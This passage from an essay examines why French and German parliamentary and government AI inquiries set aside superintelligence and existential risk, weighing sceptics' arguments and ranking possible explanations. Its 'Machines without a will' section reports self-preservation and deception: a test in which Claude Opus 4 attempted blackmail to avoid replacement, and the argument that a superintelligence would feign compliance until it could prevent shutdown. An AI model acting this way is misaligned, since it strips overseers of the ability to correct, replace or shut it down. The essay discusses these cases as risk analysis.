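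Some versions of the objection are weaker. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, build on Ganascia and find it paradoxical that believers count on a smooth curve and also predict a sudden break. The two are compatible, since water that warms at a steady rate still boils at a certain point. *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution*, a 2017 review of Ganascia's book on Le blog de Benari, objects that Kurzweil's sequence, which runs from the first cells to the personal computer, ignores the mass extinctions, whose dates follow no exponential. But Kurzweil was listing advances, and a catastrophe between two of them need not disturb the pattern. A better objection is that he chose the advances himself, and that people remember more milestones from recent times.

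Leroux and Larivée also claim that more computing power makes a machine faster but not more intelligent, and that AI cannot generate knowledge beyond the data people give it. The second claim has held up poorly. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof, found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. The model had learned from human mathematics, as every mathematician does, but its counterexample was new. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026) describes the proof, which computer proof checkers have accepted.

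Only the objection to Kurzweil's date holds up, and it would have been equally sound in any other year. It does not apply to Good, or to Bostrom, who gave wide ranges and no date.

### Machines without a will

Ganascia's other argument would matter much more if it were sound. In *Artificial intelligence: between myth and reality* (*UNESCO Courier*, 2018), he wrote that machines pose no existential threat to humanity because their autonomy is "purely technological". He argued that a machine takes in information and reaches a decision through a chain of material causes, but has no will of its own and remains bound to the objectives people have assigned to it, so it cannot turn against us.

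The argument that AI is harmless because it has no will of its own assumes, without saying so, that only something with a will can endanger humanity. Russell and Bostrom disagree. They worry about machines that pursue a badly described objective very well. Russell's usual example is a robot told to fetch the coffee. It needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Mannino and colleagues presented the general argument to German readers in 2015. A system can reach almost any final goal more easily if it continues to exist, keeps that goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent and gathers resources, so very different machines would tend to seek these same things. A superintelligence that expected to be switched off would behave as its makers wished until it had found a way to prevent this. They credit Russell with separating the problem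 of expressing a complicated goal in a programming language without unintended results from the problem of deciding what the goal should be.

Algorithms have already done damage without having a will. Mannino and colleagues recall the 2010 stock market crash in the United States, when trading programs interacted in unforeseen ways and some important shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value within minutes. The prices recovered, but Mannino and colleagues doubt that people would get the same second chance with a military system.

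Ganascia's premise about assigned objectives also fits older software better than learning systems. The developers of a language model reward some answers over others, then have to test the model to find out what it has learned to aim at. In a test staged by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail to avoid being replaced, although nobody had assigned it that aim. This does not show that the model had a will, but the argument for worry does not depend on its having one.

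In *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, a La Réserve Magazine interview about his book, Ganascia said he was convinced that there is "no determinism with regard to machines" and that we will always keep power over the decisions to be taken. These claims conflict, because if the future depends on what people do, they may act badly and lose that power. The claim that we will always keep it is itself a forecast. His reasoning about will did not depend on timing, so it fails regardless of the progress since 2018. Replies to it were in print, one of them in German, before either inquiry began.

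### Distraction from present harms

Andler put the distraction argument most clearly. He argued to Forestier that companies' alarm about superintelligence leads people to approach AI the wrong way and miss concrete risks, such as surveillance and the loss of jobs and skills, which governments could regulate sector by sector. Villani's chapter on ethics had already hinted at this argument, and researchers had pressed it on the House of Lords. It holds only if attention is scarce, talk of distant threats uses up attention that would otherwise go to present harms, and the present harms matter more.

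Parliaments have limited attention, but whether worry about catastrophic AI risks displaces worry about present harms is an empirical question. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) by showing more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophic risks worried more about them, and no less about bias or misinformation. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured the concerns of people reading headlines, and ministers may divide their attention differently, but the results shift the burden of proof to those who claim that catastrophic risks distract from present harms.

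The paper by Mannino and colleagues is a small counterexample to the argument that discussing superintelligence crowds out other AI risks. Its first half covers discriminatory lending algorithms, accidents with self-driving cars and mass unemployment, and superintelligence comes only after that.

The claim that present harms matter more depends partly on timing. In 2018 a sceptic could reasonably argue that a definite injustice in a courtroom mattered more than a possible disaster several decades away. This argument weakens with each year that machines improve, and someone who accepts the multiplication in the table would have rejected it even in 2018.

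Andler also argued that people who see superintelligence as where AI is heading forget that making systems more autonomous is a human decision, and that we could ask beforehand whether we want it. This is a good reason to discuss advanced AI early. He fears a system that proposes complete solutions to complicated social problems, such as the supply of drinking water in a poor country. If it did this well often enough, governments might trust it blindly and hand over whole areas of public life, perhaps even nuclear deterrence. He also thinks that people may be unable to control the values of a very complex system in advance. So although he doubts that superintelligence is possible, he still worries about losing control of AI, for different reasons.

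### Who gains from the story

Suspicion about motives is the sceptics' most popular argument and the easiest to misuse. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) describes transhumanism as Silicon Valley's main ideology, in the service of Californian industry. Ganascia calls the companies *pompiers pyromanes*, firefighters who start fires. According to Leroux and Larivée's account of his book, the technology giants gain publicity and political advantage by warning of a danger they are creating. Leroux and Larivée add that the companies risk little, since nobody will be angry if the singularity never comes. Andler suspects vanity as well as a financial motive. He said that Sam Altman of OpenAI, with his alarms, presents himself as something like the most important human being in history.

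AI companies may have an interest in raising an alarm, and that is a good reason to discount what a chief executive says about the power of his product. It does not follow that the danger is unreal, just as a tobacco company's interest in denying that smoking kills was no evidence either way about whether it does. Several of the people who warned of the danger had little commercial interest in doing so. Russell and Metzinger were professors, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

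Leroux and Larivée compare the alarm about the singularity with the one about the year 2000, when many computers stored years as two digits and might have failed at the turn of the century. The comparison is weak because programmers had spent years on expensive repairs beforehand, so the absence of a disaster does not prove that the warning was a trick.

Sceptics can have a financial interest in their position too. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*, the American risk researcher Seth Baum wrote that he thought most doubt about superintelligence was honest, but that companies expecting large profits from AI could use doubt to fend off regulation, much as the tobacco industry had. Yann LeCun, whom Villani cited as his authority on the singularity, worked for Facebook at the time. That does not make LeCun wrong,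 but anyone who dismisses Altman because of his employer would have to dismiss LeCun too.

Leroux and Larivée give an example of how little a speaker's motives reveal about whether a claim is true. In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive announced that Moore's law was over while presenting new graphics chips, which become more attractive if ordinary processors stop improving. A few days later Intel, which sells ordinary processors, announced that the law was alive. Leroux and Larivée ask whom to believe and answer that it is hard to say. That is right if one considers only who is speaking, but people can also count the transistors on a chip.

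## Why did the two inquiries set these subjects aside?

Both inquiries gave only brief reasons. Villani called existential threats speculative, though he made proposals about other speculative matters. The German commission called human-level machines very unlikely but did not consider how much they would matter if they were built. Other pressures probably made such thin reasons seem sufficient.

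Those pressures have to explain both why the two inquiries gave advanced AI so little space and why some French passages were dismissive. The two may have different causes, since a committee can leave out a subject without scorning it. The table ranks six explanations by how well the evidence supports them, though nearly all of that evidence is circumstantial. René Röspel, who led the SPD's members on the German commission, came closest to stating a motive, but he did not connect it with strong AI.

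| Rank | Explanation | Support in France | Support in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government or parliament wanted policy | Strong for the omission, weak for the tone | Strong, mainly because the project groups followed sectors |
| 2 | The authors wanted to reassure the public | Good | Good, though Röspel was probably thinking mainly of jobs |
| 3 | The singularity looked like a Californian story | Good, especially for the tone | Weak |
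| 4 | The inquiries chose experts with other interests | Weak | Moderate, and partly a result of the brief |
| 5 | Few institutes argued for the subject | Moderate | Moderate |
| 6 | National intellectual traditions were hostile to it | Suggestive | Weak |

### The brief

The French prime minister asked Villani for a strategy, which may explain the omission. Consistent with this, the mission wrote more about strong AI where it was not advising the government. Its clearest statement on strong AI is in the explanatory booklet, and Villani promised a later version of the report for a wider audience, with more about the field's hopes and mysteries.

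Villani's own idea of AI also led away from strong AI and the singularity. According to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale, he said on 5 April 2018 that "l'IA, c'est d'abord ce qu'on en fait" (AI is first of all what people do with it). He explained that some subjects advance on their own, but AI needs fields of application to develop. Someone who thinks this way looks at uses in hospitals, on the roads and in the army, and has no obvious reason to consider a machine that could do everything.

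Readers at the time also took the report for an industrial plan. In *(Artificial) intelligence without imagination*, the English version of his essay, Chatonsky complained that France had expected a global revolution and was getting "a five-year industrial plan". An article in European Scientist, published a week after the launch, mostly asked whether France could compete. It compared the 1.5 billion euros France planned to invest by 2022 with 13 billion for China between 2016 and 2019. It also quoted Antoine Petit, the head of the CNRS, who had warned at the launch against becoming ethics specialists while the Chinese and Americans became business specialists. None of the critics in the article objected to the lack of a chapter on superintelligence. Even the alarmist Laurent Alexandre complained only that the rest of Europe was thinking about the subject so poorly.

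The German parliament asked its inquiry to study AI and its social, economic and ecological effects, a brief broad enough to include almost any AI topic. The members narrowed it when they divided up the work. The business group's full title, given in the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), lists industry and production, finance, services and innovation. The group on work, education and research found its phase too short for so central a topic, according to its interim summary, the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020). The Social Democrats cared more about jobs than about anything else in the inquiry, and if members ran out of time even for that subject, they were unlikely to find time for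 superintelligence.

The achievements Röspel listed for his party on publication day support the same explanation. They were more research on the labour market and on how people work with machines in firms, a debate about the future of social insurance, and more say for employees in company decisions. All of these were already SPD aims, whereas nobody in the Bundestag had a comparable aim for general AI.

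The argument that national AI strategies usually make also helps explain why they tend to leave the subject out. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compared official AI documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, including Villani's report and Macron's speech at the launch. For Germany it used government papers, not the study commission's report. It found much the same argument in all four countries: nobody can stop the upheaval AI brings, a country that falls behind will lose wealth and security, and leaders can still steer the outcome. Macron said that the revolution was already happening, not fifty or sixty years away. The German government warned in its High-Tech Strategy that the fast beat the slow.

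Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the argument is inconsistent, because a force that sweeps over society leaves little for leaders to decide. The inconsistency is not a problem as long as the upheaval is near and manageable, but superintelligence would expose it. Remote superintelligence would add no urgency, and if it were near, a plan to speed up AI would look unwise. This point about superintelligence is an inference from their findings, not their own claim. But the frightening scenarios they mention as useful to politicians are the loss of billions of jobs and an international arms race, and governments know how to respond to both.

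The American evidence fits an explanation based on the inquiries' briefs better than one based on national differences. The White House report of 2016, which gave superintelligence more space than any of the others, came out of public workshops about the future of AI. The American documents in Bareis and Katzenbach's sample are later, mostly from Donald Trump's first term, and include a summit on AI for industry and a defence strategy. Their account of these documents covers patriotism, workers and free markets, but not superintelligence. By then, both the government and the purpose of the documents had changed.

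The brief is a limited explanation, because its request for industrial policy did not require Villani to call the singularity a myth. He could have left it out.

### Reassurance

Röspel's press release of 28 October 2020 contains the most direct statement of motive from either country. He wrote that AI also frightens many people, and that the commission's work was therefore "auch um eine Versachlichung des Themas" (also about making the subject more factual). He countered the fear by presenting AI as something familiar, writing "Denn letztlich" (for ultimately) it is nothing other than the next stage of digitalisation.

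That would be a poor answer to the fear of a machine more capable than people, because it assumes the point in dispute. But Röspel was probably thinking of fears about work, the subject of most of his statement. He expected AI to take over dangerous, heavy and repetitive tasks and to assist people with complex ones. His party's slogan was good work "mit und trotz KI" (with and despite AI). Digitalisation is at least a relevant comparison for someone worried about a warehouse job.

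Röspel had wanted to calm the discussion from the start. When the commission first met, in September 2018, before it had heard any evidence, he spoke of fears and promised a balanced debate that would name AI's potential as well as its risks. This aim did not commit him to playing down risks, and the commission wrote at length about discrimination and surveillance.

The motive is at least as visible in France. Villani told the April hearing that giving AI a meaning also meant explaining it, and that AI needed explaining more than any other subject. He said de Ganay and Gillot had already insisted on this. In the introduction to his report, he wanted AI explained to the public "so as to demystify it" and considered the media vital to this.

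Both inquiries treated frightening scenarios as misunderstandings to clear up rather than as claims to check, as we would expect if a wish to reassure shaped their texts. The Villani mission traced the debate about strong AI to science fiction and earlier scares about technology, and the German commission blamed AI's reputation for being all-powerful on a lack of information.

A second piece of evidence is that governments left optimistic speculation about AI uncorrected. *National Varieties of Artificial Intelligence Discourses*, Ossewaarde and Gulenc's study of AI policy in Western Europe, found that policymakers created their own myth of AI as a benevolent, heroic force that would transform national concerns for the better. Officials who disliked speculation in general would have objected to this myth too, so only a wish to keep people calm or enthusiastic explains why governments dropped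 the frightening story and kept the flattering one.

Kyrou saw the same calculation behind Villani's report. He thought a government with the slogan "tech for good" had to make its digital future both credible and desirable. That meant keeping its distance from some of the American giants' wilder ideas while telling an attractive story. This is an outside observer's interpretation, but it would explain why the report has both a sentence against the singularity and a set of short stories.

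However, an inquiry could set these subjects aside without wanting to reassure the public. The British House of Lords committee refused to make public fear the government's business and still set superintelligence aside. An inquiry that wanted to keep the public calm could also discuss the fear, as the White House report did when it described the fear of extinction and then gave reasons not to act on it. A wish to reassure would explain Röspel's and Villani's silence only if they believed that discussing the fear would increase it. De Ganay and Gillot came close to saying this when they asked for vigilance about alarmist uses of the concept of AI, but neither Röspel nor Villani did.

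### Sovereignty

Villani uses the word "myth" a few lines before he complains that California dominates people's thinking, which is the best evidence that he associated the singularity with American power. On the previous page of the English version, he writes that fantasies about AI are "often ethnocentric and based on underlying political ideologies". If he believed this, he would have been more interested in where a prediction came from than in whether it was true.

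He also told the April hearing that sovereignty was one of three key words running through every part of the report, along with experimentation and sharing. One reason was the gap between American and European investment in hardware, which he put at several tens of billions of dollars. He wanted France to lead Europe's effort because Brexit had left Britain's position confused. In his introduction he said France and Europe were in many respects "cybercolonies", an expression he credited to a 2013 Senate report by Catherine Morin-Desailly.

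One example suggests that the preoccupation affected what Villani took from his reading. In the introduction he cited Barack Obama's Wired interview of October 2016 to show that Obama knew American progress in AI could be a tool of soft power, the ability to influence other countries without force. One of the two interviewers was Joichi Ito of MIT, whom Villani's team also heard. Obama also discussed general AI at some length, calmly and without calling it a myth, but Villani used the interview only as evidence about American power.

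The explanation still has three weaknesses. One is that fear of dependence can lead a country to study strong AI as well as to set it aside, because a government worried about foreign control of AI has more reason than others to examine what foreign companies are trying to build. When Bitkom asked in July 2026 for AGI to become a national priority, it was concerned about Germany's economy and security, much as Villani had been about France's, but by then AGI looked closer.

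French suspicion of foreign companies had limits. Villani told the April hearing that several of them, including DeepMind, Fujitsu and Samsung, had chosen France for new investment and had announced it on the day he presented his report. He was pleased, though he passed on his fellow researchers' fear that the foreign laboratories would absorb them. When he welcomed DeepMind, he did not describe its pursuit of general AI as part of an American story that France should resist.

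The German case is the last weakness in this explanation. *Culture by design* (Hasselbalch, 2020) traces how Europe's agenda for "trustworthy AI" in 2018 and 2019 became a way of positioning European culture in a global contest over data. The study commission worked in those years and wanted AI to follow European values, so its members shared at least part of that outlook. But they excluded strong AI because of a forecast, a reason anyone in any country could have given, and did not present it as an American idea.

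### The choice of experts

Villani's team heard Stuart Russell, a specialist in long-term risk, yet the French inquiry treated the subject less seriously than the German commission, which heard no such specialist. Villani later told parliament that every European expert agreed with him. The German commission acknowledged that scientists disagree about how close machines can come to human abilities, although none of its nineteen experts had worked on the question.

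Comparing two inquiries is a weak test, especially since Russell may have talked only about weapons or research, but it does count against the idea that the witnesses decided the tone. In Germany, the choice of experts probably affected the depth of the treatment rather than the tone. No one on the commission could easily have drafted a chapter on how to control a very capable machine, and no one had a professional reason to ask for one.

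One such person may have made a difference on the European Commission's expert group on AI. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had co-written a paper on superintelligence in 2015, was one of its 52 members, many of whom came from industry. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 include a short passage about possible longer-term concerns, with a footnote that gives superintelligence as an example and adds that many people consider it unrealistic. That is little, but it is more than the Bundestag's commission wrote on the subject.

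Some general evidence also suggests that it matters whom an inquiry asks. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany. They found competing ideas of AI's future within each country and argued against treating national views as uniform. If Germans disagree about AI's future, a different selection of them could have produced a different text.

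However, much of the effect of choosing these experts goes back to the brief. The German parties nominated people for the disputes they expected, and they expected those disputes because of how they understood the inquiry.

### Advocates

When their inquiries began, France and Germany had no equivalent of the institutes in Britain and the United States that studied these subjects. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from 2012, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California was older than both. If this difference explains why the French and German inquiries set the subjects aside, officials in countries with such institutes should have given the subjects more attention, and in 2016 they did. The Oxford and Cambridge researchers gave evidence to the House of Commons committee and got most of the commission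 they had asked for, and the White House took up much of what safety researchers told it.

The argument had already reached Germany. Mannino and colleagues had published their paper almost three years before the study commission first met. But a small charity's discussion paper was no substitute for lobbying. Institutes abroad could write to the White House or to a Commons committee because both invited written evidence. On the German commission, an outsider needed a party's nomination to get a seat.

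Contact with researchers did not by itself lead to recommendations on general AI. De Ganay and Gillot met Bostrom and Armstrong, and the House of Lords committee visited the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, but neither report made any such recommendation.

In 2024 the French government's new AI commission was brief on the most serious risks, even though hundreds of experts had by then signed the Center for AI Safety's widely reported statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, a hostile review of the commission's work, accuses it of confusing that statement with an open letter from a different institution. The review also accuses it of dismissing cybersecurity risks in two sentences, although AI already outperformed 88 per cent of human hackers in certain competitions. The review may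 be unfair, but if its accusations are right, the commission knew about the statement and had not looked at it closely enough to identify it correctly.

Advocates may therefore be necessary for a serious treatment, but they are clearly not sufficient. The review also hints that officials have a reason to write carefully about risk when they expect informed critics to check those pages line by line. This effect came too late for Villani, whose critics in 2018 were more interested in his proposals on industrial policy and ethics.

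### Intellectual tradition

France has a long tradition of criticizing modern myths. Roland Barthes, its best-known representative, argued in the 1950s that myths make what people have brought about look natural, and therefore closed to political debate. Villani's passage on the singularity fits this argument well, because he objected to the idea that technology has only one path. Bareis and Katzenbach apply the same tradition to the policy documents themselves, and cite the "apparently always imminent" arrival of general AI as an example of a myth. They also quote the Canadian scholar Vincent Mosco, who calls myths "neither true nor false, but living or dead".

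Ganascia's *Le mythe de la Singularité* was a more direct possible source. It came out in spring 2017, a few months before the mission began. Villani used its title word for word in his introduction, and his team heard from Ganascia. Villani may have borrowed the phrase from the book, or he may just have used "myth" as an ordinary word. His introduction does not cite Ganascia, Barthes or any other critic of technology.

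The evidence against this explanation is stronger than the evidence for it. Chatonsky, who belongs to the French cultural world that the theory describes, complained that Villani considered what is specific to France in economic but not cultural terms. At the launch, Macron spoke, as Descartes had, of making humanity master and possessor of nature, which is not what one would expect from a tradition suspicious of technological myths.

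The German version of the theory points to the tradition of technology assessment, which usually dealt with existing tools. But its practitioners in Germany also had a method for studying imagined futures. In 2000, John Grin and Armin Grunwald edited *Vision Assessment*, a book on how to examine the visions of the future that surround a new technology and how those visions affect present decisions. Grunwald headed the Bundestag's technology assessment office throughout the commission's work. The commission could have asked for an assessment of strong AI as a vision, without any forecast, so the technology assessment tradition does not explain why it did not.

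A better clue is Vater and Geitz's finding that the study commissions' reports came to include fewer concrete recommendations. A commission that hesitates to tell members of parliament what to do about existing systems is unlikely to advise them about hypothetical ones. This points to a change in parliamentary habits rather than a philosophical tradition.

This scepticism has continued since the two inquiries ended. In its 2025 position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp), the organisation AlgorithmWatch objected both to chief executives who praise AI as humanity's saviour and to those who see it as an existential threat, arguing that both fail to address the real questions of responsibility. It also wrote that it takes the long-term risks of highly powerful systems seriously, which is more than Villani had conceded. Kate Crawford and Cathy O'Neil had made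 a similar case for accountability in the United States, so this emphasis is not especially German.

### Where a national explanation fails

Bareis and Katzenbach did find differences between countries. Germany's vision was about manufacturing, "AI made in Germany" and constitutional values, and France's was about humanism, which Macron illustrated with Descartes and Prometheus. The Americans wanted to free their companies and workers, and the Chinese leadership wanted social order. But these differences are all about what AI is for, and they don't let us predict how any of the four countries would treat the question of whether machines might one day escape human control.

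The French record is also not uniform enough to support an explanation based on national differences. The Villani mission dismissed existential threats but heard from Russell, and de Ganay and Gillot accepted that strong AI was possible.

The dismissive language appeared outside France and Germany too, in the House of Lords report and in some of the comments sent to the White House. Positions also changed within countries faster than intellectual traditions do. Bareis and Katzenbach note that American policy on AI changed substantially after the 2016 election, and Bitkom's call to prepare for AGI came less than six years after the German commission's report.

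Timing partly explains why the inquiries set these subjects aside. Villani and the Lords made nearly the same decision in the same spring. The researchers who advised them had seen neural networks recognize objects in photographs and beat top players at Go, but no network had yet written a usable page of prose. Yet the White House report was even older and gave the subject more room.
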